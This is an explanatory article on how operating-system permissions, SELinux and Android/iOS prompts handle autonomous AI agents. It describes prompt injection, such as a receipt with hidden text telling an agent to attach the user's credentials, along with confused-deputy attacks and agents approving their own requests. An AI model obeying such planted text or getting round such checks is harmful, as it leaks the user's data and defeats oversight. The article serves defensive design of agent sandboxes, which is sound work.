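# Why operating system permissions built for human-driven apps fit autonomous agents poorly

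## How an operating system decides what a program may do

An operating system, such as Windows, macOS, Linux, Android or iOS, is the software that starts a computer's other programs and controls their use of files, devices and network connections. All of these systems have permissions, which are rules about which program or account may use which resource. The designers of these rules mostly assumed that a person would be at the screen, starting each sensitive action and able to answer a question about it. That assumption fits AI agents poorly. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps towards a goal set by a person, and it often works with that person's full authority while the person does something else.

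*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) traces the mismatch to an assumption behind sixty years of access-control design, namely that trusted code fixes in advance which requests a program will make. This assumption fails for an agent, which decides what to request as it runs.

### One access check

A running program, called a process, cannot fetch a file from the disk by itself. It has to request the file from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. On Linux, it calls the function open() with the file's path, such as /home/ana/Downloads/receipt.pdf.

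Every process carries a user ID, a number that it normally inherits from the program that started it and that traces back to someone's login, in this case Ana's. According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page, the kernel follows the file's path one directory at a time and checks whether the process has permission to search each directory. If the process lacks permission for any of them, the kernel stops and returns the error "Permission denied". The file itself has nine permission bits, divided into three sets that each cover reading, writing and executing. The kernel uses the first set if the process's user ID matches the file's owner, the second if one of the process's groups matches the file's group, and the third in all other cases. Ana owns the receipt, so the first set applies, and the process can read the file if that set's read bit is on. A process that runs as root, the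 administrator account, traditionally bypasses these restrictions.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, still supplies much of the field's vocabulary. It compares a permission check to a guard at the door in a wall around each object. The guard admits a visitor only if something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. On Linux, the guard knows the file's owner and permission bits, and the visitor presents a user ID. Two of the paper's design principles are that the system should check every access to every object and refuse access unless a rule allows it.

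Linux's file permission check uses very little information. It doesn't consider which program is requesting the file, what the program will do with the contents, or whether the user is at the keyboard.

### Principals and ambient authority

The principal is the party on whose authority the system believes an action is taking place. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "the unit of accountability". In the check above, the principal is Ana's account, and the system treats her browser, her PDF viewer and her agent all as Ana.

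Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain why systems settled on such a coarse unit. A rule stored with a file has to name the parties it admits, and administrators can keep such lists correct only if the names are few and change slowly. People and their accounts meet that condition, but processes don't, because they come and go all the time. They knew of no system that stored rules this way and treated each process as a separate party.

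A user could open a second account for risky programs, but the software engineer Sophie Alpert (2025) observes in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* that everyone does all their work under one. She found no good way to give an agent access to everything on her computer except her password manager, her bank and the file that holds her cloud credentials.

Miller and his co-authors also give the standard definition of ambient authority, which is authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone deemed worthy. Similarly, a process that calls open() presents no credential for the particular file, and the request succeeds or fails. In a system with keys, the program would have to hold and present a token for that one file. Ambient authority is convenient, but it lets a program use a power without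 naming it. An outsider can exploit this to turn a trusted program into a "confused deputy" that misuses its access on the outsider's behalf.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's best-known principle is least privilege: every program and every user should have only the access the job requires. They value it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody has misused a privilege.

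Ana's PDF viewer breaks the rule because it needs only one file but can read all of hers. People have put up with this because the viewer's code is fixed. Unless it is faulty or malicious, it opens the file Ana clicked on and doesn't use its access to the others.

An agent may use permissions it doesn't need, and the permissions it does need are hard to specify in advance. Wei and Xiong point out that least privilege assumes a known set of needed permissions, while an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet chosen. In their example, an agent writing a report on some approved records could draft it on the user's own machine or send the records to an outside analysis service. If its permissions exactly matched the second plan, they would technically satisfy least privilege, but the agent would still disclose the records unnecessarily.

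*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that new subgoals turn up as an agent works, so a fixed set of permissions wide enough for every task the agent supports will often be too wide for any one of them. The model also can't be relied on to pick the narrower tool. In a 544-scenario test cited in the paper, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

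### Permission and isolation

A permission settles whether a program may use something. Isolation settles whether the program can reach it at all.

Linux offers both. Besides the permission bits, the Linux manual describes ways to give a process its own root directory or a private arrangement of the whole directory tree. If a process's tree contains only a folder of receipts, Ana's tax return has no path in it. A request for the tax return fails with "No such file or directory" instead of "Permission denied", and Linux never checks the rule on the file.

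Isolation is the stronger of the two barriers but the less selective. Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that people on a system that only isolates them might as well each have a private computer. An agent in an empty compartment cannot damage Ana's files, but it cannot find her receipts either. Someone has to give it access to the receipts and a way to return its answer, which means deciding again what to permit. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sandboxes, the general name for such boundaries. An agent that may read an internal data source, summarise it and write a report can leak secrets through that sequence of legitimate steps.

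### What an AI agent is and how it acts

In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison proposed the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is a program that the model can request by name, such as one that writes a file, sends an email or runs a command.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition and traces one task through the loop. A user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, assembles a prompt from the request, the earlier conversation, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a structured request to call the weather service. The runtime makes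 the call, appends the result to the list of messages and passes the whole list back to the model, which then outputs a request to call a tool that writes the file. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a maximum number of steps.

The model only produces text. The runtime, or a process it has started, makes every access, so unless someone has set up a separate account, the kernel treats the agent as one more program with Ana's user ID. The agents in the study, OpenClaw and similar open-source systems that run on the user's machine, need access to local files, the credentials for the user's online accounts and keys for the model service.

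Agents act on a computer in three ways.

- **Running commands.** The agent types text commands into a shell, the program that starts other programs, and reads the output. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes this feedback as cleaner than a picture of the screen, since each command returns a code for success or failure, and the actions as far more consequential and harder to reverse.
- **Screen automation.** The agent takes a screenshot, works out where a button is, and simulates the click or keystrokes. The app that receives the click then acts with its own permissions, much as if Ana had pressed the button.
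- **Calling an app action interface.** The app offers a set of named functions for assistants to call, as with AppFunctions on Android and App Intents on Apple's systems. Here the request states the act itself, for example "send this message to this person", which gives the system something to compare with a rule.

Earlier work reviewed in *ASIL* (2026) found that agents became more efficient when they used programming interfaces instead of screen pixels, but success rates are now close. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) gave the same model the same tasks through a screen and through a text interface. The scores were within four points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the model did better with the screen in two of four competitions. Declining to offer an action interface therefore does not keep agents out of an app.

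Current agents also mix these methods within a task. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) says that commands made up 40.7% of the actions of Alibaba's agent on one test of desktop work and 55.1% on a newer version of the test. In *HybridCUA* (2026), the agent uses a single shell tool to run either commands or short scripts that click at given screen coordinates. A rule that covers only one method doesn't stop an agent from using the others.

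Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because current language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data in a prompt, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

### The receipts example

Suppose that Ana tells an agent to find last month's receipts in her Downloads folder, add them up and email the total to her accountant. A human assistant would need no further explanation. On an ordinary desktop account, with no protection beyond the file check above, the task takes at least these separate accesses:

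| What the task needs | What the same access also allows |
|---|---|
| List the Downloads folder | Browse every folder that Ana can open |
| Read the receipts | Read her tax returns and her cloud credentials |
| Run a program that extracts the amounts and adds them | Run any other program as Ana, including one that restarts itself at each login |
| Write a working file | Overwrite, encrypt or delete any file she owns |
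| Look up the accountant's address | Copy the whole address book |
| Contact the model's servers, if the model runs elsewhere | Send whatever the agent has read to any other server |
| Send one email | Write to anybody in Ana's name, with any file attached |

If the agent works through the screen, it needs to see the display and simulate input. It can then read whatever else is open and press any button Ana could press, perhaps including the one that approves its own request.

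Zhao and colleagues describe the gap between the two columns when they write that users authorise "task intent" while operating systems expose "resource primitives", that is, general powers over files, networks and processes. Wei and Xiong trace how the user's intent is lost when an agent sends mail. The user wants to send one particular summary to one particular person, but the agent receives a credential that lets it send mail, and the mail server checks only that the credential is valid. None of these steps restricts the agent to that summary and that recipient.

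An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. It might use the date a receipt was downloaded instead of the date on the receipt, or pick the wrong contact who shares the accountant's first name. Access control cannot prevent the first error because, as *AC4A* (2026) notes, it can ensure only that actions stay within the permissions, not that the correct action happens. A permission that named the accountant's address would prevent the second.

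An attacker could also send Ana a receipt with hidden text telling the agent to attach her credentials file to the email. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks that plant malicious instructions in data an agent is likely to read. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the underlying weakness. He says designers should assume that an injection can do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and should focus on safeguards outside the model that limit its actions. Operating system permissions are one such safeguard, so it matters how closely they can fit a task like Ana's.

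### Five questions for every permission system

Permission systems differ in what they check and when. We can compare them by asking five questions about each, starting with the plain file check.

1. Who does the system take to be acting? For the file check it is Ana's account, whether the request comes from her or from her agent.
2. When does someone decide the permission? The owner or the system sets the bits before any process asks, often when the file first appears. For an agent, a decision that early comes before the plan exists.
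3. What does the grant name? A grant is a recorded decision to give a permission. The file's bits name a file, a class of users and a kind of access. They have no place for a purpose or a recipient.
4. How long does the grant last? The bits stay as they are until someone changes them, and withdrawing access later does not recall what a program has already read or sent. Agent designs have their own trouble here. In a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found few that let users edit or revoke a permission once they had given it.
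5. Where does the system assume that a person is present? The file check needs someone only at login. Other systems put a question on the screen and wait for an answer, which supposes that somebody is there to read it. The agents that Pirch and colleagues describe can also start work on a timer or on an incoming message, when there may be nobody at the machine.

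## User accounts and SELinux, with rules written before the program runs

The file check on Ana's laptop comes from an era when many people worked at terminals connected to one computer, which held everybody's programs and data. Some of these machines offered no protection. Saltzer and Schroeder put many of the most widely used batch-processing systems of 1975 in this group, because a determined user could get at anything stored on them. Other systems isolated users from one another, and a few let a file's owner list who could use it.

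These designs guarded against other people. In an airline's booking system, for example, a reservation clerk might be allowed to book and cancel seats only for passengers whose names he could supply, while a boarding clerk could print the whole passenger list. A program ran with the authority of the person using it, who, in Saltzer and Schroeder's words, "assumes accountability for the actions of an executing program".

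They did see that one person might need two identities. Someone in charge of valuable information could do unrelated work under a second principal that had no access to it, so that an accident could do less harm. Alpert observed that people don't use this kind of second account in practice.

Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles matter for agents. Separation of privilege requires two keys, which different people or programs can hold, so that no single deception opens the lock. An agent that can click the button approving its own request holds both keys. Psychological acceptability means people should be able to apply the protection correctly and routinely. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a user who has to translate what he wants protected into a very different specification language "will make errors".

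### Anderson's reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, addressed a harder version of the problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a machine and write their own programs on it. The designers therefore had to expect a hostile programmer among the users. Operating systems of the time had 100,000 instructions or more. Much of that code had unrestricted access to memory, and nobody could check all of it for mistakes.

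Anderson proposed concentrating the checking in one small mechanism, which he called a reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the user may do. The system must always invoke the monitor, even for the operating system's own code. The monitor must also be tamper-proof, and small enough for people to analyse and test so that they can establish that it is correct.

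These conditions make the checking reliable, but access still depends on the user's authority. Anderson wanted each program limited to what its user was authorised to reach, whether or not the user had written it. Even a flawless reference monitor of this kind would let Ana's agent open her tax return while looking for receipts, because Ana is allowed to open it.

### The confused deputy

A program can also hold authority that its user lacks. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes one such case at Tymshare, a company that rented time on shared computers. The program was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run.

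1. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare's programmers changed the compiler so that it also recorded which language features people used. It wrote these statistics to a file in SYSX.
3. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
4. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
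5. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The system found that the compiler had a licence for that directory and agreed. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Nobody had broken an access rule. Hardy also says that the code for writing debugging output was correct until its programmers added the licence. The compiler acted for both the user and Tymshare, and it had no way to specify whose authority applied to which file.

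The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could not refuse every file in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access there. Refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

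Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, the file-by-file tokens that Miller and his co-authors compared to keys. Each token identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The user would hand the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate token for its statistics file. A user without a token for BILL could not direct the compiler's output there.

Ana's agent can become a confused deputy when it reads a receipt with hidden instructions, because it has the right to read her credentials file and the attacker doesn't. The agent is also easier to confuse than the compiler was, because a language model receives Ana's request and the attacker's text in the same prompt, while the compiler received a file name in a place reserved for file names. Capabilities would help only partly, because somebody must choose which files to hand over. Ana asked for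 "last month's receipts" and left the agent to find out which files those were.

### SELinux labels and type enforcement

Under ordinary file permissions, Ana can change who may read her files, and so can any program running as Ana. Security specialists call this discretionary control. Mandatory access control adds rules that ordinary users and their programs cannot relax. Security-Enhanced Linux, or SELinux, builds this kind of control into the Linux kernel and can treat two programs differently even when the same person runs them.

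*Using SELinux*, the manual for Red Hat's widely used commercial version of Linux, explains that every process and file carries an SELinux label with fields for a user, a role, a type and a security level. Most rules use only the type, so this method is called type enforcement. For example, the Apache web server runs with the type httpd_t, and the pages it serves normally have the type httpd_sys_content_t. A process's type is also called its domain.

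Android uses SELinux too, and the Android Open Source Project gives this rule as an example:

`allow untrusted_app app_data_file:file { read write };`

| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| allow | Grant the access described in the rest of the line |
| untrusted_app | to any process of this type, which Android gives to apps by default |
| app_data_file | when it tries to use something with this label |
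| file | that is a file, as opposed to a directory or a network socket |
| { read write } | in order to read it or write to it |

The rule allows ordinary apps to read and write files labelled as app data. It does not separate one app's data from another's. Android does that mainly by giving each app its own user ID.

SELinux allows only the access that its rules permit. The kernel applies these rules after the ordinary permission check, and a request has to pass both. SELinux can therefore block access that a file's permission bits would allow, but it cannot grant more.

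Red Hat's *Targeted Policy* demonstrates this with a test file in the web server's directory. At first, Apache serves the file. The administrator then changes the file's type to one meant for Samba, a file-sharing service, without changing the permission bits. Apache now answers the same request with "403 Forbidden" because no SELinux rule allows it to read the file, even though the permission bits still do.

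A process can change its domain when it starts a new program. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* illustrates this domain transition with passwd, the program that changes passwords. Linux keeps password data in a protected file with the type shadow_t, which a user's shell should not be able to change. The passwd program has the type passwd_exec_t. When the user runs it from the shell, the new process enters the passwd_t domain, and a rule allows that domain to update the protected file. A process can enter passwd_t only by running a program labeled passwd_exec_t. Ordinary permission checks use only the user ID, but SELinux also takes account of which program is running.

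### Why desktop programs usually run unconfined

On a typical desktop, SELinux does little to restrict an agent. Red Hat's default policy confines almost every service that listens on a network, along with some system utilities, but it puts logged-in users, including those with administrative privileges, in a domain called unconfined_t. According to Red Hat's *Unconfined Processes*, only the ordinary permission rules restrict processes in this domain, and if an attacker takes one over, SELinux does not block access to the system's resources and data.

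When an unconfined user starts a program, the program can still move into its own domain if someone has written a policy for it. Most downloaded programs have no such policy. If Ana starts a newly installed agent from her shell, the agent stays in her unconfined domain, and so do the commands it runs, except for the few programs that have their own domains.

The default accommodates how people use personal computers. They install programs that the policy's writers have never heard of and use them to open whatever files they like. Red Hat's manual offers two choices for running a custom application alongside SELinux: let it run unconfined, or write a policy for it.

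An administrator could confine Ana instead. SELinux has several restricted user types, including a guest with no network access and a user who can reach the network only through a web browser. But programs inherit the permissions of the user who runs them, so these restrictions would apply to both Ana and her agent, and the agent could still do anything Ana could.

### What an expert can know in advance

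SELinux rules depend on an expert being able to work out what a program needs before it runs. The user has no role in the decision when the program requests access. If SELinux denies the request, the process receives an error and the system logs the refusal for the administrator.

This assumption holds well for a web server. The server reads its pages from known directories, listens on known ports and does much the same work every day, so one specialist can write a policy that thousands of organisations use. If an attacker takes over the server and tries to read people's home directories, SELinux blocks the attempt because serving web pages never required that access.

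AppArmor, a similar system that is on by default in Ubuntu, can help administrators write the rules. Each application's rules are kept in a profile that lists the files and permissions it needs. According to Ubuntu's documentation, a profile can run in a learning mode that permits violations and logs them. An administrator can watch a server for a while, add the legitimate accesses to the profile and then start enforcing it. This would work less well for an agent whose tasks change from day to day, because a log of one day's work would mostly show the access needed for that day's tasks.

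The usual signs of trouble don't work for agents either. Geiger (2026) points out in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* that a coding agent's ordinary work requires the same access to the shell, the user's files and the network that a program under an attacker's control would use. Suddenly opening a shell would look suspicious in a web server but is routine for an agent.

SELinux labels also don't distinguish between the tasks a shell is used for. Course slides from 2003 by Tresys Technology, a company that taught SELinux policy writing, give a sample rule that lets users' processes run any file with the type shell_exec_t. The shell has that type whatever the user wants it for. Ana's agent might use the shell to add up receipts at ten o'clock and to delete old backups at eleven, and the process would have the same label both times, because the label records what the process is rather than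 which task Ana set.

An administrator could give last month's receipts their own type and create a domain that can read none of Ana's other files. SELinux would then enforce something close to her request. But someone would have to know which files were relevant before the agent started looking, and write different rules for the next task.

SELinux rules must be written before the program runs, and it isn't clear who would write them for an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent has no developer who can set its access rules in advance, only a user who types a request in ordinary language and may know nothing about security. The paper suggests that a system might infer the rules from the request, or that a company's administrators might write a mandatory policy, but it regards the problem of specifying policies as unsolved. Few users could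 write SELinux rules themselves. The rules are written in the kind of specification language that Saltzer and Schroeder warned would lead people into errors.

### The case for an outer limit

Even so, broad rules can be useful because the agent's reasoning cannot change them. In a 2026 article on its agent products, Red Hat contrasts limits in the kernel with safeguards built into or around a model, which the model may be able to reason its way past. Red Hat sells the kernel-based kind, but the way SELinux works supports its point. SELinux compares labels without using the prompt, so a persuasive instruction in a receipt doesn't affect whether it allows access.

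If an administrator gives Ana's agent its own domain with no access to files labelled as credentials, hidden text could still lead the model to look for them, but the kernel would block access. The same would happen if the agent ran a script it had written, since the new process would normally stay in the agent's domain. The administrator can write this rule without predicting the agent's plan, because no plan should involve those files.

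Such a limit leaves the agent free to misuse everything inside it, for example by emailing the receipts to the wrong person.

Limits on a program also depend on the kernel that enforces them. Attackers could exploit a recent Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail, through a kernel interface for cryptography. SELinux can deny an automated program access to that entire interface, which many such programs do not need, but it cannot block only the request that triggers the flaw.

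### Policies written for agents in 2025 and 2026

A few developers have begun to write SELinux policies for agents. PuzzlePod, an open-source project for running agents in sandboxes on Linux, includes one such policy. In March 2026, *Add make rpm, fix SELinux policy, add CI RPM builds*, by the Red Hat engineer maxamillion (2026), gave PuzzlePod's agents their own domain, puzzlepod_agent_t. The agents had previously shared a type with the background service that manages them.

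Agents and the service that manages them had shared one type, which caused ten contradictions in the policy. SELinux has "neverallow" rules, which name permissions that no other rule may grant. The project wanted to forbid agents some actions that the managing service needed to perform, so the policy both allowed and forbade the same access for the shared type. The change gave agents and the service separate types and applied the prohibitions only to agents.

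An automated review of the draft found two more problems. Some launch files still started agents under the service's label, which would have let those agents avoid the new restrictions, and the developers corrected this. The new domain also lacked permission to run tools that the documentation promised to agents, including Python, the version-control program git and the data-transfer program curl. Because an agent that can run Python can write a program for almost any purpose, the list of permitted tools does little to limit the agent. Most of the protection has to come from the prohibitions and from limits on file and network access.

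NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source system for running agents, uses SELinux as one of several layers. Red Hat lists SELinux alongside Landlock, which restricts file access, and kernel features that filter system calls and isolate the network. In Red Hat's tests with Claude agents, SELinux and Landlock also worked on a developer's laptop without administrator privileges.

OpenShell allows network rules to be added while an agent is running. Red Hat explains that nobody knows at the start which outside services an agent will need, so each sandbox begins with no outbound access. When OpenShell blocks a connection, it reports the missing rule to the agent. The agent can then propose a narrow addition, which a developer outside the sandbox accepts or rejects. In an optional mode, the system approves low-risk additions itself after four automated checks, including whether a program could use credentials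 at a destination it could not reach before. A separate policy engine enforces these rules, and the administrator still controls SELinux's own policy.

Smaller tools are meant to make policy writing easier for individuals. WarGloom's *selinux-agent-confinement* generates SELinux rules that restrict a coding agent to labelled project directories and keep it out of the rest of the user's home directory. Its page showed no installations. A hobbyist installer for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, similarly adds user-approved directories to the agent's AppArmor profile. Both tools set access by project, which is easier to specify in advance than a task.

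Existing rules can also interfere with an agent's own protections. Ubuntu's security documentation explains that AppArmor can stop ordinary programs from using user namespaces, a kernel feature that many sandboxes need, unless a profile allows it. The blog post *Unblocking Claude Code Sandbox bwrap issue* (2026) describes a user whose Claude Code sandbox kept failing because it could not set up its private network. He fixed it by adding an AppArmor profile for bwrap, the program that builds the sandbox. Before that, he had disliked the sandbox mode because it kept stopping at random.

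*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) applies mandatory rules outside the kernel, to an agent's tool calls. Each tool has a sensitivity level, and the rules depend on that level and on where the information behind a call came from. One policy allows only low-sensitivity tools when untrusted retrieved text has triggered the call. Another, aimed at confused deputies, stops an untrusted agent from using more sensitive tools, either directly or through a trusted agent.

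These rules can use information that SELinux doesn't have, such as whether the idea for an email came from Ana or from text in a receipt. But they check only the tool call itself, so if the agent has permission to run a script, they may not cover what the script does next. SELinux would still apply its rules to every file the script tried to open.

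## Permission prompts on Android and iOS, 2008 to 2020

There were too many phone apps for specialists to write an SELinux-style policy for each one. Google's store offered more than 250,000 apps by July 2011 (Felt, Ha and colleagues, *Android Permissions*, 2012), and Google did not review them. Phone makers instead confined every app by default and let the user decide on exceptions.

### Each app as its own principal

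Android runs each app under its own user ID, instead of the user's, and gives it a directory owned by that ID. This makes each app a separate principal. Because the apps' IDs differ, the ordinary Linux file check keeps them out of each other's files. iOS also isolates its apps.

According to *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), Android differs from traditional systems mainly in that its apps "are not considered to be fully authorized agents for user actions". The paper illustrates the traditional approach with desktop ransomware, which can encrypt all of a user's files without breaking any access rule.

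An action on Android generally needs the developer's consent as well as the user's, and the platform must also allow it. When a user shares a photo between two apps, the user picks the receiving app, the first app offers the photo and the second accepts it. Android ensures that sharing the photo gives the second app access to nothing else.

This rule protects Ana from being tricked into handing over data that another app controls. But it also prevents her from authorising an agent to read everything on her phone. If her bank's app offers no way to share statements, she cannot give the agent permission to read the app's files.

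### Lists at installation, 2008 to 2015

Some resources lie outside every app's compartment, such as the address book, the camera and the phone's location. Android defines a named permission for each, such as READ_CONTACTS for reading the address book. Version 2.2 had 134 permissions. Each app was packaged with a manifest, a file in which the developer listed the permissions the app might use. The user saw this list on the last page before installation and could accept all of it or cancel. Accepting gave the app those permissions for as long as it stayed on the phone.

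Felt and her co-authors tested whether people noticed and understood the permission lists. In September 2011 they advertised an online survey inside Android apps, offering a free music download for taking part, and collected 308 valid responses. A month later they met 25 Android users in a coffee shop and asked them to install a coupon app on their own phones while thinking aloud. They did not tell these participants that the study was about security.

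About 17% of the survey's respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The direct observations gave the same figure, with 4 of 24 participants looking at the list. Another 10 knew it existed but ignored it, and the other 10 had never noticed it. Three participants said they used to look but had stopped. One woman had stopped worrying about location because so many of her apps requested it. Felt and colleagues suspected warning fatigue, since about 90% of apps displayed at least one permission warning.

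Users also understood permissions poorly. Only 8 of 302 respondents answered all three questions correctly in a multiple-choice quiz. The marking was strict, and 53% of the answers included at least one correct choice, so many people had a partial idea of what a permission meant. The screen's wording misled some of them. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it allowed credit card charges as knew it allowed calls.

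The lists did help a minority. One in five coffee-shop participants could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. The researchers concluded that the system was neither a total success nor a complete failure.

These results apply to a screen that Android has since abandoned. Mayrhofer and his co-authors say Android 6.0, released in 2015, changed the system because users were not equipped to make such decisions at installation.

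### Runtime prompts and grants that expire

Since Android 6.0, apps have had to request sensitive permissions while running. Later versions gave users more control over how long a grant lasts.

| Android version | What the user can decide |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 5.1 (2008 to 2015) | Accept the whole list or cancel the installation |
| 6.0 (2015) | Allow or refuse each sensitive kind of access while the app runs, and change the answer later |
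| 10 (2019) | Allow location only while using the app |
| 11 (2020) | Make the same choice for the camera and microphone, or allow any of the three "Only this time" |

Android still grants low-risk permissions, including ordinary internet access, at installation without asking the user. Apps cannot display a prompt for a few especially powerful permissions, such as reading other apps' notifications. The user has to find the setting and switch it on.

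Android's *Request runtime permissions* describes how an app should ask for permission. Suppose Ana has installed a shopping app on an Android 11 phone, and the app's developer has listed the location permission in the manifest.

1. Ana taps "Find shops near me". The app calls checkSelfPermission(), and the system replies that the app does not have the permission.
2. The app asks the system whether it should first explain the request. If so, the app displays an explanation on its own screen.
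3. The app calls launch(), and Android displays a dialog. The app cannot change the dialog, which names the kind of access but gives no reason for it.
4. Ana can allow access while she is using the app, allow it only this time, or refuse.
5. Android records her answer and reports it to the app.
6. The app asks Android's location service for her position. The service looks up the app's user ID in the central record of permissions, finds the grant and returns the location.

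If Ana chose to allow access while using the app, Android repeats only the last step the next time the app wants her location. The grant applies to the app and the kind of data. It isn't limited to shops, so the app can use the same grant to show her advertisements for a restaurant.

If Ana refuses an app the same permission twice, Android stops showing the dialog for that permission, and she has to go to the settings to grant it.

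Android 11 added an "Only this time" option to permission prompts (Android Developers Blog, 2020). The permission lasts while the app is on the screen and for a short time afterwards. It can last longer if the app has started a foreground service, which is background work accompanied by a permanent notification. Android 11 also withdraws sensitive permissions from apps that nobody has used for a few months. In December 2021, Google began extending this automatic reset to phones running Android 6 to 10 (Android Developers Blog, 2021).

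iOS displayed prompts for some kinds of data before Android did, at the moment when an app first tried to use them. Apple's documentation says that the system asks on the app's behalf and includes a sentence from the developer explaining why the app needs access. In a talk for developers, Apple calls this sentence a purpose string and gives examples that would fail its review of new apps. The purpose string therefore supplies what Android's dialog leaves out. But the developer writes it when building the app, so it describes a feature and not the particular occasion on which the user sees it. iOS also doesn't hold the app to the stated purpose once it has the data.

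### What apps did out of sight

Asking for permission only at first use relies on later uses resembling the first. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured how apps used their permissions. They modified Android to log every permission check and gave the phones to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week.

The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% came when the user had no sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off. Most requests were harmless. The most common, a check for a network connection, came about once every three seconds. But apps also checked for location permissions thousands of times a day, and Android's GPS icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

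At the end of the week, the participants saw screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used a sensitive permission. They would have blocked 35% of 423 such requests, usually because the app didn't seem to need the data or because they considered it private. They would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see or otherwise knew were running, and 43% of those from apps running invisibly.

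Asking every time was unworkable because apps requested the 12 permissions that Wijesekera and colleagues considered sensitive 213 times an hour on average. Asking once for each app and permission would have been bearable, but when the same person judged the same app and permission twice, the two answers agreed only 51.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 83.5% when the app was also visible both times or invisible both times. The researchers therefore recommended asking separately about visible and invisible use, and they tried predicting people's answers so that the system could ask less often.

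The researchers' scheme would have produced about 29 prompts per person in the first week, plus another seven while the phone was idle. They wrote that it was "not clear how to handle prompts when the user is not available".

This study also covers an outdated permission system. Its phones ran Android 4.1, which granted all permissions at installation, so none of the 27 million requests produced a prompt. Android 10 made background location a separate permission, and users can now allow access only while using an app, which reflects the distinction between visible and invisible use. However, an app with a permanent notification still counts as in use, even when the screen is off.

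### How people answered runtime prompts

The largest study of the newer prompts, *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021), covered 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, who kept a research app on their own phones for 30 days in 2019 and 2020. The study recorded 36,152 permission decisions and followed about 30% of them with a short survey.

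People refused 16.7% of the requests. Their reasons suggest that many were thinking about what the app did. They most often granted a permission because they wanted a feature that needed it, and often refused one because they thought the app shouldn't need it. Few said they just wanted the screen to go away. But these reasons are self-reported, while Felt's team observed behavior, so comparing the two studies can't show how much attention improved.

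The results support asking at the time of use. When people installed an app, they were bad at predicting which permissions it would request. Once they were using it, they expected 72% of the requests they saw. They refused 12.2% of the expected requests and 26.9% of the unexpected ones.

People also refused fewer requests when they came with an explanation, 7.1% compared with 15.4% of those without one. Cao and colleagues did not judge whether the explanations were good or true, but they cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps that found many incorrect explanations. An explanation can help someone make a better decision, but it can also persuade them to accept a request they should refuse.

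In 24% of the surveyed grants, people would have preferred to give the permission only temporarily, but most of the phones in the study did not have this option. Android 10 let people limit location access to when they were using the app, and two thirds of those who granted access there chose that limit.

### Taking permission from a tap

When a user taps a camera button, a dialog asking whether the app may use the camera adds little. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues argued that such prompts teach people to ignore them, because they mostly interrupt something the user already meant to do. They proposed that the system treat the tap itself as permission, and built a prototype in ServiceOS, a research operating system.

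In the prototype, a trusted component of the system manages the camera and supplies the camera button, because an app with its own button could report a press that never happened. The app can choose where the button goes but cannot draw on it or read the taps. When Ana presses it, the trusted component takes a photo and passes it to the app. The app never gains access to the camera, so it cannot take another picture later.

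A file picker works the same way. The system displays Ana's files, she selects one, and the app receives only that file. This access resembles the capabilities Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler, and Ana's selection creates the token. Roesner and her co-authors extended the idea to copying and pasting, dragging and dropping, and spoken commands such as "Take a picture".

The method works only if the system can verify that a person saw the button and pressed it. The button therefore has to be opaque and fully visible, and it becomes active only after staying in place for 200 milliseconds, so an app cannot slide it under a moving finger. To ensure that the tap is real, the prototype's kernel passes input from the physical touchscreen, mouse or keyboard only to the app in use, and "No application can artificially generate user input for other applications."

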